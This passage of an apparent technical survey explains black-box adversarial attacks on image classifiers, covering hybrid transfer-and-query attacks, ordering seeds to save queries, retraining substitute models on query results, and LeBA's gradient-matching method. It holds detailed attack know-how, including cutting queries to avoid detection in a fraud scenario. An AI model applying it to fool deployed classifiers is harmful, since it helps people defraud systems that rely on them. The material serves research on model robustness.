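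Some of the saving in queries comes from transfer examples that work immediately and need only one query each. The rest comes from shorter searches when the other transfer examples fail. On ImageNet, only 3.4% worked immediately, so nearly all the saving came from shorter searches. On MNIST, 62.8% worked immediately, and for the remaining seeds, AutoZOOM's queries per adversarial example found fell from 3,248 to 770. If we assume that AutoZOOM's failures from the original seeds were all among these remaining seeds, shorter searches account for about 54% of the saving on MNIST and immediate successes for the rest.

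Immediate successes tend to occur on easy seeds, so they save fewer queries than you would expect from their number. When AutoZOOM started from the original seeds, it needed twice as many queries per success on those that did not transfer as it did overall. Even for these harder seeds, a failed transfer example was usually a good starting point. Across both MNIST attacks, the original seed was better for at most 28 of the 1,000 images.

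A later survey, published in 2023, shows how strong this simple method can be. Suya and colleagues first tested ODS-RGF, an attack that uses gradients from four substitutes to guide its search. It averaged 1,242 queries with a 97.7% success rate. They then used the same substitutes with Square Attack, a random search that normally uses none. They tried transfer examples first and ran Square Attack only on the images where these failed. This cut Square Attack's average from 2,317 queries to 117, and every attack succeeded.

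Better starting points may have contributed little to that result. If 95% of the transfer examples had succeeded on the first query and the other images had still taken 2,317 queries each, the average would also have been about 117 queries.

### Matching the substitutes to the target

Transfer examples helped much less against robust targets, which are networks trained on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool. Suya and colleagues attacked two such networks, this time with untargeted attacks. With transfer examples from ordinary substitutes, the number of queries AutoZOOM needed for each adversarial example it found fell only from 50,102 to 49,776 on MNIST and from 2,632 to 2,532 on CIFAR-10. NES needed about 17% fewer queries on MNIST but less than 1% fewer on CIFAR-10.

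Suya and colleagues suspected that the substitutes were the wrong kind of network. Ordinary networks respond to faint patterns that a small perturbation can change, while robust networks seem to rely more on the main features of the image. An adversarial example that changes only the faint patterns would then have little effect on a robust target. To check this, they replaced the three ordinary CIFAR-10 substitutes with two robust ones, a DenseNet and a ResNet.

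| CIFAR-10 target | Substitutes | Transfer examples that worked | Queries saved, AutoZOOM | Queries saved, NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Ordinary | 10.1% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Robust | Robust | 40.7% | 20.5% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 63.6% | 77.1% | 68.9% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 18.4% | 35.7% | 31.2% |

Using robust substitutes instead of ordinary ones quadrupled the transfer rate against the robust target but cut it by more than two thirds against the ordinary one. Suya and colleagues tried all 31 combinations of the five substitutes, and no mixture did well against both targets. Using all five gave a transfer rate of 63.5% against the ordinary target and only 9.5% against the robust one. They suggest that an attack on a mixed group focuses mostly on the ordinary networks, because these are easier to fool and fooling them reduces the combined loss fastest.

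An attacker who does not know whether the target is robust or ordinary can find out from the first few images. Suya and colleagues propose trying different groups of substitutes and keeping whichever transfers best, though they did not test this. The rates in the table suggest this would take few queries. If an attacker tried 20 seeds with each group against the robust target, we would expect about 8 successes with the robust substitutes and 2 with the ordinary ones. Against the ordinary target, we would expect about 4 with the robust substitutes and 13 with the ordinary ones. The attacker might well make these 40 queries anyway, and can then use the better group for every later image without changing any substitute's weights.

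### Attacking the easiest seeds first

Some seed images take far more queries than others. Suya, Evans and Tian showed this in the poster *Adversaries Don't Care About Averages* (2018), where they tried to make a CIFAR-10 classifier label 500 pictures of cats as ships. A small share of the pictures accounted for much of the average number of queries. They then ordered the pictures by the probability that the classifier gave to "ship", highest first. When the attacker wanted 50 successes with AutoZOOM, this order took 3.7% of the queries that a random order took, and about 1.5 times the lowest possible number.

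This matters if the attacker does not care which images succeed. The poster's example is medical insurance fraud, where each adversarial image has some value and each query adds to the risk of detection. In their online summary of the hybrid attack, *USENIX Security 2020*, Suya and colleagues argue that the average number of queries per seed can overstate how many such an attacker needs by orders of magnitude.

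Even with transfer examples, some seeds need far fewer queries than others. On ImageNet, the easiest tenth of the seeds that failed to transfer took an average of 1,522 queries each with NES, compared with 14,828 for all 100 seeds. Suya and colleagues split the hybrid attack into two phases to exploit this difference.

In the first phase, the attacker tries one transfer example for every seed and runs no searches. It starts with the seeds whose transfer examples fool the most substitutes, and breaks ties in favor of seeds that took fewer PGD steps. The idea is that an image that quickly fools several substitutes probably has a large region around it that the target misclassifies too. This order depends only on the substitutes, and the attacker learns the number of steps while making the transfer examples, so sorting takes no queries.

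In the second phase, the attacker searches from the transfer examples that failed. By now the target has returned scores for each of them, and the attacker uses these to estimate how far each image still has to go. For a targeted attack, the estimate is

$$\ell(x', t) = \max\left(0,\ \max_{i \neq t} \log f_i(x') - \log f_t(x')\right),$$

where $f_i(x')$ is the probability that the target gives to class $i$, and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. Suppose the leading class has a probability of 0.60 for two images, and the wanted class has 0.05 for one and 0.001 for the other. The losses are $\log 12 \approx 2.5$ and $\log 600 \approx 6.4$, so the attacker searches from the first image before the second. The query that tested the transfer example has already supplied these probabilities.

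In the second phase, ordering images by the target's scores worked much better than ordering them by the substitutes' results. On the robust CIFAR-10 target with ordinary substitutes, finding ten more adversarial examples after the first phase took an average of 1,248 queries when images were attacked in order of the target's loss, 3,465 in order of PGD steps on the substitutes, and 26,336 in random order.

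The next table shows how many queries the whole attack takes in total with AutoZOOM. In the "perfect foresight" column, the attacker knows in advance how many queries each seed will take, which no real attacker could know. In the random baseline, the attacker takes seeds in random order and searches from each one until the search succeeds or reaches the limit, then moves to the next.

| Target | Successes wanted | Perfect foresight | Two phases | Random baseline |
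|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust CIFAR-10, 1,000 seeds | 10 | 10.0 | 20.4 | 24,054 |
| | 50 | 50.0 | 218.2 | 125,327 |
| | 100 | 107.8 | 826.2 | 251,917 |
| ImageNet, 100 seeds | 1 | 1.0 | 28.0 | 15,046 |
| | 5 | 3,992 | 18,351 | 135,406 |
| | 10 | 34,949 | 78,844 | 285,855 |

Sorting the seeds explains only a small part of the reduction from 24,054 queries to 20.4. Suya and colleagues also ran the first phase alone with the seeds in random order, and ten successes took 100.8 queries. Most of the reduction comes from postponing every search until the attacker has tried all the one-query attempts. Sorting the seeds by PGD steps then cuts the remaining queries to about a fifth. The advantage of sorting shrinks as the attacker wants more successes, and for 50 it is only a little over twofold (218.2 queries compared with 496.6). An attacker who wants every seed gains nothing from sorting, because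 working through all 1,000 seeds takes about 1.66 million queries in any order.

Without a substitute, attacking images in order of loss can take more queries than attacking them in random order. When Suya and colleagues ran AutoZOOM from the original ImageNet photographs, the first success took 32,490 queries in order of loss and 22,178 in random order. For ten successes, however, sorting by loss reduced the total from 421,365 to 257,594. They suggest that ImageNet networks overfit to natural photographs, so the scores for an unmodified photograph poorly predict how hard it will be to attack. Transfer examples are not quite natural images, and the target's scores for them seem to predict the remaining work better.

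All these savings come with fixed substitutes, and they affect how many more queries tuning the substitutes could save. On the robust CIFAR-10 target, an attacker who wants ten adversarial examples already needs only 20.4 queries, and testing each example takes at least ten. Tuning could save many more on ImageNet, where ten successes take 34,949 queries even if the attacker knows the best order in which to attack the images. Only about three of the 100 transfer examples succeed immediately, and the attacker has to search for the rest. Reducing the number of queries further would require a more efficient search, or substitutes whose transfer examples succeed more often or start the search closer to success.

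The two-phase order also makes tuning harder to use. The first phase gives the attacker only one answer per seed to train on, and by the time the searches have produced more, the attacker has tried a transfer example on every seed. A tuned substitute could then help only with seeds whose first transfer example failed, and the attacker would have to make new transfer examples for them. Suya and colleagues tested tuning with mixed results, but they took the seeds in random order and so did not face this problem.

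## Does retraining on leftover query results improve the substitute?

Suya and colleagues used the same tuning procedure on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's colour photographs. Retraining cut the number of queries per adversarial example by about a third on MNIST but raised it by as much as two thirds on CIFAR-10. They offered explanations for the difference but tested none of them.

### What went into the training set

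A search that estimates gradients makes two kinds of query. The attacker first queries probes, which are copies of the current image with a little random noise added, only to estimate the gradient. The attacker then moves the image along the estimated gradient and queries the result. Suya and colleagues kept only the moved images for retraining. Each step brings these images closer to one of the target's class boundaries, so the target's labels for them should reveal more about where that boundary lies.

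They started with a training set of the 1,000 seeds with their correct labels and added the kept images to it. Once this set grew larger than the dataset's standard training set (60,000 images for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10), they tuned the substitutes on a random sample of the standard size. Tuning after every seed would have required too much computation, so they updated the substitutes every 50 seeds on MNIST and every 100 on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 seeds, 19 updates on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10 could affect later seeds. They did not try tuning on ImageNet because both the attacks and the retraining required too much computation.

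By-products quickly outnumber ordinary images in such a set. AutoZOOM makes about one probe per step, so roughly half of its queries produce an image worth keeping. Starting from the CIFAR-10 seeds, it used 1,117 queries per seed, so the first 100 seeds would leave about 56,000 images and push the set over the cap at the first update. The 1,000 seeds would make up less than 2% of the set, and nearly everything else would be a variation on one of 100 photographs. NES makes many probes per step, so it leaves fewer images for the same number of queries.

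### What tuning did to transfer and to queries

Suya and colleagues tested tuning in two experiments. In the first, every search started from the original seed, so tuning was the only change. In the second, they tuned the substitutes during the full hybrid attack, in which searches start from failed transfer examples. In both, they measured how often the tuned substitutes' transfer examples worked on 1,000 images that the attack had not used, averaged over five runs. The attacks were targeted for ordinary target models and untargeted for robust ones.

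| Target | Search | Transfer, fixed | Transfer, tuned on searches from seeds | Transfer, tuned in the hybrid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | AutoZOOM | 60.6% | 64.4% | 74.7% |
| MNIST, ordinary | NES | 60.6% | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| MNIST, robust | AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| MNIST, robust | NES | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | AutoZOOM | 65.6% | 8.6% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | NES | 65.6% | 33.4% | 40.7% |
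| CIFAR-10, robust | AutoZOOM | 9.4% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | NES | 9.4% | 9.3% | 10.7% |

On both datasets, by-products from NES produced better substitutes for ordinary targets than those from AutoZOOM. AutoZOOM's images may be less useful because it takes many small steps, so each image is almost identical to the last. Retraining also did less damage on CIFAR-10 in the hybrid attack, where searches are shorter and leave fewer by-products.

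The next table shows how these changes affected the hybrid attack as a whole.

| Target | Search | Queries per example found, fixed | Queries per example found, tuned | Success, fixed | Success, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | AutoZOOM | 282 | 194 | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| MNIST, ordinary | NES | 1,000 | 671 | 89.2% | 92.2% |
| MNIST, robust | AutoZOOM | 49,776 | 42,755 | 7.5% | 8.6% |
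| MNIST, robust | NES | 69,275 | 51,429 | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | AutoZOOM | 276 | 459 | 98.2% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | NES | 340 | 427 | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | AutoZOOM | 2,532 | 2,564 | 65.3% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | NES | 7,317 | 7,303 | 38.0% | 37.6% |

On the ordinary MNIST target, starting AutoZOOM from the fixed substitutes' transfer examples cut its queries per adversarial example from 1,610 to 282. Tuning the substitutes saved only another 88 queries.

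On the robust MNIST target, tuning the substitutes saved more queries than using fixed ones had. With AutoZOOM, the fixed substitutes saved 326 queries per adversarial example, and tuning saved another 7,021, a 14% reduction. Most of that reduction came from the attack succeeding on about 11 more of the 1,000 seeds. The attacker still used about 3,700 queries per seed, only about 2% fewer than before tuning.

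The CIFAR-10 result also shows that a comparison with the wrong baseline can hide a harmful update. AutoZOOM without a substitute needed 1,203 queries per adversarial example, and the hybrid attack with tuning needed 459. Comparing only these two would show a 62% saving, but the same hybrid attack with fixed substitutes needed only 276 queries.

These query counts are averages over a whole run, including the seeds attacked before the first update, so the final substitutes were probably better on MNIST, and worse on CIFAR-10, than the averages suggest.

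### Are the by-products too much alike?

Suya and colleagues suspected that the by-products were too similar to their seeds to train a CIFAR-10 network well. Li and colleagues' active-learning results make this plausible, since their attack needed far fewer queries once they chose images that were far apart.

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, found something similar when they tried to copy classifiers outright. They ran Papernot's Jacobian procedure for six rounds, starting from 100 images. The copy reached 62.65% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), but only 25.11% on CIFAR-10. On photographs of house numbers it reached 17.16%, while a copy trained on random noise reached 77.68%. They attribute the low accuracy partly to how closely the generated images resemble the starting ones. The six rounds also produced only 6,400 images, so a shortage of data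 may have contributed.

Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the MNIST by-products also clustered around a few seeds, and tuning helped there. To explain the difference, Suya and colleagues pointed to work by Carlini and others on which images a network learns from best. In the later version of that work, *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (2019), Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot ranked training images by how much each must change before a classifier mislabels it. More typical images need larger changes. They trained networks on sets of 5,000 images from different parts of the ranking. On MNIST, the most atypical images gave the best accuracy, nearly 99%. On CIFAR-10, fairly typical images were best, and the set starting at the 60th percentile gave 77%.

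By-products are atypical by this measure because the search has pushed them towards a class boundary, but they only loosely match Carlini's atypical images. Many of those CIFAR-10 images were ambiguous or mislabelled, whereas by-products are mostly ordinary photographs with small changes. Carlini and colleagues found that atypical images were the better choice on CIFAR-10 for training sets above roughly 20,000 examples, and Suya's tuning sets could hold 50,000. But a network may learn much less from 50,000 variations on a few hundred photographs than from 50,000 separate ones. Carlini's experiment also measured accuracy on natural images, and the early substitute attacks had already shown that accuracy is a poor guide to transfer.

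### Does the substitute forget?

Tuning may also erase some of what the substitute learned in its original training, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This can happen when a network trains on new data without revisiting the old. An attacker could check for substantial forgetting without querying the target model by comparing the substitute's accuracy on labelled, ordinary photographs before and after tuning.

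Experiments outside black-box attacks suggest that the effect of retraining depends on the labels as well as the images. In *AMUN*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples labelled with the network's own wrong predictions. The network stayed fairly accurate even when it trained only on these examples. Accuracy fell further when they used other labels or other images. They argue that the network's own wrong predictions do little harm because they match what it has already learned.

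A substitute attack usually provides the opposite kind of label, one that contradicts the substitute's prediction, because a failed transfer example fools the substitute but not the target. The attacker wants this correction, but training on it may disturb the substitute more. The *AMUN* result is only indirect evidence here, since the target will often label such an image correctly.

*Learning to Unlearn* (2023) describes an experiment closer to the attacker's task, which corrected a pretrained ImageNet network on natural photographs it had misclassified. When there were many photographs to correct, the network forgot more without regularisation (extra training terms that limit how much the network changes) than with it, and the gap widened as the number of photographs grew. A batch attack produces tens of thousands of leftover query results, so it could well have this problem.

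### Does the substitute become the wrong kind of network?

The MNIST substitutes became much harder to fool as they learned from the target. Before tuning with NES, 96.6% of the attacker's own attacks fooled all the substitutes at once, and afterwards only 25.2% did. This makes sense because the target probably still labels most of the altered images correctly, and training on altered images with mostly correct labels is close to the usual way of making a network robust.

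Such a change could hurt the attacker on CIFAR-10, because the robust substitutes that Suya and colleagues tried earlier transferred poorly to the ordinary target. *RobustBlack* (2024) also reports that a robust substitute made attacks on undefended ImageNet networks less effective. In the hybrid attack with AutoZOOM, tuned substitutes had a transfer rate of 19.7% on CIFAR-10, close to the 18.4% for robust substitutes, so tuning may have had a similar effect.

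The results on the robust CIFAR-10 target count against this explanation. Robust substitutes had a transfer rate of 40.7% on that target, while ordinary substitutes started at 9.4%. If tuning had made the ordinary substitutes robust, their rate should have risen well above 9.4%, but it reached only 10.1% to 10.7%. Tuning seems to have removed what helped the CIFAR-10 substitutes transfer to ordinary targets without adding what helps against robust ones.

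The substitute models may have been too small. Suya and colleagues used three simple networks, partly because deeper ones transferred only slightly better and took much longer to tune. A small network may have to lose some of what it learned earlier to fit thousands of altered photographs, while digits leave more of its capacity free.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, offer another reason why altered images can help or hurt. They trained CIFAR-10 substitutes on adversarial examples of different strengths and found that weak ones improved transfer but strong ones reduced it. Both made the substitute smoother, meaning that its gradient changed less between similar images, which helps transfer. But both also turned the substitute's gradient away from the target's. The gain in smoothness outweighed this drift when the changes were weak, but as they grew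 stronger, smoothness improved little while the gradients kept drifting apart. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the drift occurs because the training images no longer resemble natural ones. By-products from a search that uses its full perturbation limit might have the same effect.

### Mixing in ordinary images

Suya and colleagues proposed two remedies, both left for future work, one of which is to tune on a mixture of normal seeds and by-products. Their training set already contained the 1,000 seeds, but these made up less than 2% of the total and could do little to balance the rest. A proper test would fix the share of ordinary images, perhaps at half of each training batch. Adding these images takes no queries if the attacker already has labels for them, but using the target's answers instead takes one query per image.

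Methods for copying a classifier already use a related technique called replay, which keeps old queries and trains on them again alongside new ones. Kariyappa and colleagues ran their attack with and without replay and found that replay raised the copy's accuracy by an average of 7.3% without extra queries. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) and *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) both describe methods that store earlier queries for the same reason.

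This kind of replay would probably add little to the hybrid batch attack, which already sampled from all its earlier by-products. Its training set lacked the ordinary images on which the substitutes had first trained.

The most encouraging result comes from QueryNet, an attack presented in *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021). Its substitutes start with random weights and learn only from the target's answers. Against a WideResNet-28 target on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value, QueryNet needed an average of 16.0 queries, compared with 53.1 for Square Attack. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

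The training data in QueryNet cover thousands of photographs from the beginning. QueryNet first queries the target with all 10,000 unmodified test images and trains on the full scores. It then makes one new query for each image that does not yet fool the target, retrains on a random sample of everything collected so far, and repeats. Suya's hybrid batch attack instead finishes with one seed before starting the next, so it has by-products from only 100 photographs at the first CIFAR-10 update.

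Breadth is therefore a likely reason for QueryNet's success, but its use of untargeted attacks and its search for the best network design for each substitute may also have contributed. When QueryNet used ordinary published designs instead and went without its improved version of Square Attack, the average rose to 35.3 queries. Chen, Huang and colleagues did not compare substitutes that keep learning with substitutes left fixed after the first round of training, so the value of the later updates is unknown.

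Varying images artificially is less promising than using real photographs. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* heavily alters its stored images to make them more diverse, which may suit an attacker who wants an accurate copy. But Zhang and colleagues found that common ways of varying training data usually made substitutes worse for transfer attacks. When they blended pairs of training images, the share of targeted transfer examples that fooled a ResNet-50 fell from 39.4% to 17.0%, and to 6.1% with stronger blending.

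### Limiting the damage

The other proposal by Suya and colleagues is to tune only some of the substitutes and leave the rest fixed. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who kept the best single substitute fixed could still use it alone, with its transfer rate of 53%. The fixed networks might also protect the whole group, since attacks on mixed groups of robust and ordinary substitutes seemed to concentrate on whichever networks were easiest to fool. If tuning makes a substitute harder to fool, attacks would likewise concentrate on the fixed ones, and the tuned ones would contribute little even where they had improved.

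An attacker can also save a copy of the original weights and monitor the transfer rate. At a rate of 65.6%, about 13 of 20 transfer examples should work, compared with about four at 19.7%. A failure as bad as the one on CIFAR-10 would therefore show up within a few dozen seeds. Detecting it and restoring the old weights would take no extra queries, since the attacker tests the transfer examples anyway.

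Suya and colleagues (USENIX Security 2020) call it an open question whether tuning a substitute on query results can work on complex datasets. Since then, *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) has described fine-tuning a substitute on outputs stored from earlier attacks, and Yang and colleagues have also trained the substitute's gradient to match changes in the target's scores. For targets that return only labels, *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) still lists training a substitute on collected queries as future work.

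Regularising the substitute may be a better use of training time than retraining it on leftover query results, because regularisation can improve the substitute before the attack begins. Zhang and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even when they change slightly. For attacks on a ResNet-50 using CIFAR-10 substitutes, this raised the targeted transfer rate from 39.4% to 74.7%, and adding a penalty on how quickly the substitute's outputs change with the pixels raised it to 85.5%. Training used the standard dataset and no queries to the target. None of the studies in this group tried the same regularisation while retraining on leftover query results, where it might also limit forgetting. An attacker who starts with a regularised substitute would have fewer failed transfer examples to learn from, and fewer queries left to save by retraining.

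## How can a substitute learn the target's gradient from score changes?

The hybrid batch attack trained its substitutes to reproduce the target's answers, but the attacker uses only their gradients, both to make transfer examples and to steer a search. A model can closely match another's outputs and still have a very different gradient. For example, the functions $x$ and $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the first is always 1 while the slope of the second varies between −9 and 11.

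The Learnable Black-Box Attack (LeBA) of Yang and colleagues therefore trains the substitute's gradient directly. The attacker compares the target's scores before and after each small step of a search, and adjusts the substitute until its gradient predicts the change. The training needs no extra queries because the search already makes them. Yang and colleagues built the attack in three stages, SimBA+, SimBA++ and LeBA, and only LeBA changes the substitute's weights.

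### Choosing pixels with the substitute's gradient

SimBA tries pixel values in random order, and many of its queries don't help the attack. When Guo and colleagues tested random directions on a ResNet-50, changing a single pixel value, either up or down, lowered the probability of the true class in only 73% of cases. In the other 27%, the attacker would use two queries and make no progress. Smooth, wave-like patterns spread over the whole image worked in 98% of cases.

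SimBA+ uses a substitute to choose more promising pixel values. If $M_i$ is the substitute's gradient at pixel value $i$, the attacker picks that value with probability

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{|M_i|}{\sum_j |M_j|}.$$

A value with a gradient of 0.03 is three times as likely to be selected as one with 0.01. Favoring larger gradients should help if different networks are sensitive to the same parts of an image. Yang and colleagues argue that they are, using gradient maps from an Inception-V3 and a ResNet-152.

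The other change is to spread each step over neighbouring pixels. Let $q$ be an image that is zero everywhere except for a 1 at the chosen value. The attacker blurs $q$ with a Gaussian kernel $W$, a small table of weights that are largest in the middle, and uses the blurred spot, $\delta = q * W$, as the direction. Yang and colleagues reason that neighbouring pixels affect the classifier in similar ways. The 98% figure for smooth patterns suggests that blurring may also reduce wasted queries.

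SimBA+ ignores the sign of the substitute's gradient. The attacker always tries adding the spot first and subtracts it only if that fails. Using the sign to choose which to try first could avoid some of these second queries if the substitute gets the sign right more than half the time.

Blurring also has a drawback, because neighbouring spots overlap and the steps are no longer at right angles. SimBA's guarantee on the total distance from the seed then fails, and the attacker has to enforce the perturbation limit directly. If an image $x'$ ends up further from the seed $x$ than the limit $\epsilon$, the attacker shrinks the whole change until it fits:

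$$\text{clip}(x') = x + \frac{\epsilon}{\|x' - x\|_2}(x' - x).$$

With the limit of 16.37 and a distance of 20, the attacker multiplies the change by 16.37/20, or about 0.82. Yang and colleagues print this ratio upside down, which would multiply the change by 1.22 and move the image to a distance of 24.4. They clearly intend the ratio given here, since they say the step keeps the image within the limit and cite Cheng and colleagues, who use the standard projection.

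### Alternating the search with a transfer attack

SimBA+ still begins at the unmodified seed, and it can get stuck at an image where changing any single spot doesn't improve the result. SimBA++ addresses both problems by running a transfer attack at the start and again at regular intervals. A transfer attack changes every pixel at once, so it can move the search past an image that small local changes no longer improve.

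The transfer attack is called TIMI, for translation-invariant and momentum-iterative. With momentum, each step follows a running total of the gradients so far, with older ones counting for less, so one unusual gradient cannot redirect the attack. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) introduced the translation-invariant part in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They argue that an adversarial example made for one image on one network depends too closely on the regions that particular network uses, so they look for a change that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image.

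Done directly, this would be slow. Shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction produce 21 × 21 = 441 copies, and each needs its own gradient. But a convolutional network responds in nearly the same way to an image and to a slightly shifted copy, so Dong and colleagues assume that the gradients are nearly the same too. Averaging shifted copies of one gradient is the same as blurring it, so the attacker needs to calculate only one. With both parts combined, a TIMI step is

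$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{W * \nabla_x J(x_t)}{\|W * \nabla_x J(x_t)\|_2}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\, m_{t+1},$$

where $J$ is the substitute's loss on the true label, which the attacker wants to raise, $m$ is the running total, $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

SimBA++ works in cycles of 20 rounds. In the first round of each cycle, the attacker takes ten TIMI steps on the substitute and queries the target once with the result. The other 19 rounds are SimBA+ steps, which take one or two queries each, so a cycle takes between 20 and 39 queries. At SimBA's usual rate of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per step, a cycle would take about 28 or 29.

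The printed algorithm reverses this schedule. Its condition, "if i mod nQ", is true when the round number is *not* divisible by 20, so code copied from it would run the transfer attack in 19 rounds out of 20. The search would also come first, although it needs a gradient map that the attacker saves only during a transfer attack. Yang and colleagues describe the transfer attack as a warm start for the search, and they label the number 20 as the TIMI interval in their launch script, *run_attack.py*. Both details fit one transfer attack every 20 rounds.

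### Adding updates to the substitute

LeBA keeps the SimBA++ schedule and adds a store of query results. For one image it runs as follows:

1. Query the seed and record the target's probability for the true class.
2. In round 0, and in every 20th round after that, run TIMI on the substitute from the current image, clip the result and query it. Save the substitute's gradient map for the next 19 rounds.
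3. In the other rounds, pick a spot using the saved map, add it with a step size of 0.1, clip and query. If the attack has not come closer to success, query again with the spot subtracted.
4. After each query in step 3, store the image before the step, the image after it, and the target's probability for each.
5. When the store holds 24 of these pairs, train the substitute on them and empty the store.
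6. At the end of each round, keep the new image if it is closer to success than the old one. Stop when the label changes or after 10,000 queries.

The attacker uses a loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack to judge whether an image is closer to success, but uses the probability of the true class to train the substitute.

The attacker stores unsuccessful steps as well as successful ones, because a step that raises the probability of the true class is as informative about the gradient as one that lowers it, even though it does not help the attack. Suya and colleagues, by contrast, kept none of their probes for training.

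The TIMI queries do not go into the store. Yang and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely reason is that ten TIMI steps change the whole image by a large amount, and the method works only for small changes.

Two details of the algorithm affect how often the substitute is updated. The store starts empty for each image, so an attack that succeeds within 23 search queries produces no update, while one that needs hundreds of queries produces many. The printed algorithm also checks at the end of each round whether the store holds exactly 24 pairs. A round can add two pairs and take the total from 23 to 25, which this check would miss. Checking for at least 24 pairs, or capping the store at 24, would fix this.

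An update affects the search only from the next transfer attack, because the attacker uses the saved gradient map until then. From that point, TIMI follows the improved gradient, including its signs, and the attacker chooses spots from a better map for the next 19 rounds.

LeBA also has a test mode, in which the attacker skips step 5. It is then identical to SimBA++, except that the substitute may have weights from an earlier training run. SimBA++ with the original weights is thus the fixed-substitute version of the same attack, which allows a fair comparison.

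### Turning score changes into equations

Yang and colleagues call their training method High-Order Gradient Approximation. A plainer name is gradient matching. It relies on a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats a curved function as a straight line over a short distance. Let $P(x)$ be the target's probability for the true class, and let $g_T$ be the gradient of $\log P$ at $x$, which the attacker cannot see. For a small step $\Delta$,

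$$\log P(x + \Delta) - \log P(x) \approx g_T \cdot \Delta.$$

The attacker knows every term in this equation except $g_T$. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.78, the left side is $\log(0.78/0.80) \approx -0.025$, so the hidden gradient multiplied by the step must be about −0.025. Each stored pair gives one such equation.

Logarithms keep the equations comparable as an attack progresses. Falls from 0.50 to 0.45 and from 0.10 to 0.09 are both 10%, so both give a log change of −0.105. Without logarithms, the first change would be five times the second, and the early part of an attack would dominate the training.

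Cheng and colleagues use the same kind of measurement to guide their search, but only at the current image. LeBA uses the measurements to update the substitute's weights, so they can still help after the search moves to another image.

*Explicit Gradient Learning* (2020) applies a similar idea to minimizing an unknown function. It points out that the usual approach, fitting a model to the function's values and then differentiating the model, does not guarantee an accurate gradient. Because a black box returns only values, the method cannot learn from examples of the gradient. It instead learns from pairs of nearby points, whose differences in value show the average slope between them. Yang and colleagues likewise considered training an extra network to correct the substitute's gradient, but they chose to retrain the substitute itself because they expected that to be easier.

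The approximation gets worse as steps get longer, because doubling the step doubles the change that the attacker wants to measure but roughly quadruples the error. Guo and colleagues plotted the probability of the true class against step size, and the average change was almost a straight line. This suggests that the approximation is reasonable for small steps, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because averaging over many directions hides curves that bend in opposite ways, and they plotted the probability itself, not its logarithm.

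A later method, *Optimistic Gradient Learning with Hessian Corrections* (2025), adds second-order terms to Explicit Gradient Learning to make the gradient more accurate. LeBA has no such correction, but it gets part of the benefit when a first step fails and the attacker tries the opposite one. Suppose adding a spot changes the log-probability by +0.01 and subtracting it changes it by −0.03. No straight line fits both, since a slope that predicts +0.01 for one step must predict −0.01 for the other. The best linear fit predicts +0.02 and −0.02, which is half the difference between the two measurements. ZOO uses the same symmetric difference, which cancels the second-order error.

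### The two losses and the scale factor

Let $S(x)$ be the substitute's probability for the true class and $g_S$ the gradient of $\log S$ at $x$. The attacker can calculate $g_S$ exactly, and $g_S \cdot \Delta$ is the change that it predicts for a step. The main training loss, which Yang and colleagues call the backward loss, is the average squared error of these predictions over the 24 pairs:

$$l_B = \text{mean}\left[\left(g_S \cdot \Delta - \gamma\,(\log P(x + \Delta) - \log P(x))\right)^2\right].$$

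The forward loss is closer to ordinary fine-tuning and compares the probabilities themselves at the image before each step:

$$l_F = \text{mean}\left[(S(x) - P(x))^2\right].$$

The attacker minimises $l_B + 0.01\, l_F$. Despite its small weight, the forward loss could noticeably influence training when the two networks differ in confidence, because the two losses measure quantities of different sizes. A single small step may change the log-probability by only a few hundredths, whereas two networks can easily disagree about a probability by 0.2. An error of 0.2 in the probability adds 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 to the total, as much as an error of 0.02 in a predicted change.

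The scale factor $\gamma$ allows the substitute's gradient to be longer or shorter than the target's. One network may be much more confident than another, so that its probabilities change faster for the same step, even if both are sensitive to the same pixels. This difference does not matter to the attacker, because TIMI divides each gradient by its length and SimBA+ uses only relative sizes. Without $\gamma$, much of the training would go toward rescaling the gradient unnecessarily.

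To estimate $\gamma$, the attacker compares the average size of the changes that the substitute predicts with the average size of those observed at the target:

$$r = \frac{\sum |g_S \cdot \Delta|}{\sum |\log P(x + \Delta) - \log P(x)|}, \qquad \gamma \leftarrow 0.9\,\gamma + 0.1\,r.$$

The sums run over the stored pairs, and the attacker updates $\gamma$ after calculating the losses. $\gamma$ starts at 3, which assumes that the substitute's log-probability changes three times as fast as the target's. If the first 24 pairs give a ratio of 2, $\gamma$ moves only to 2.9. If every later batch also gave 2, $\gamma$ would take about seven updates in total, or 168 search queries, to reach 2.5. This slow average limits the effect of an unusual batch on training, but it also lets a poor starting value persist for a while.

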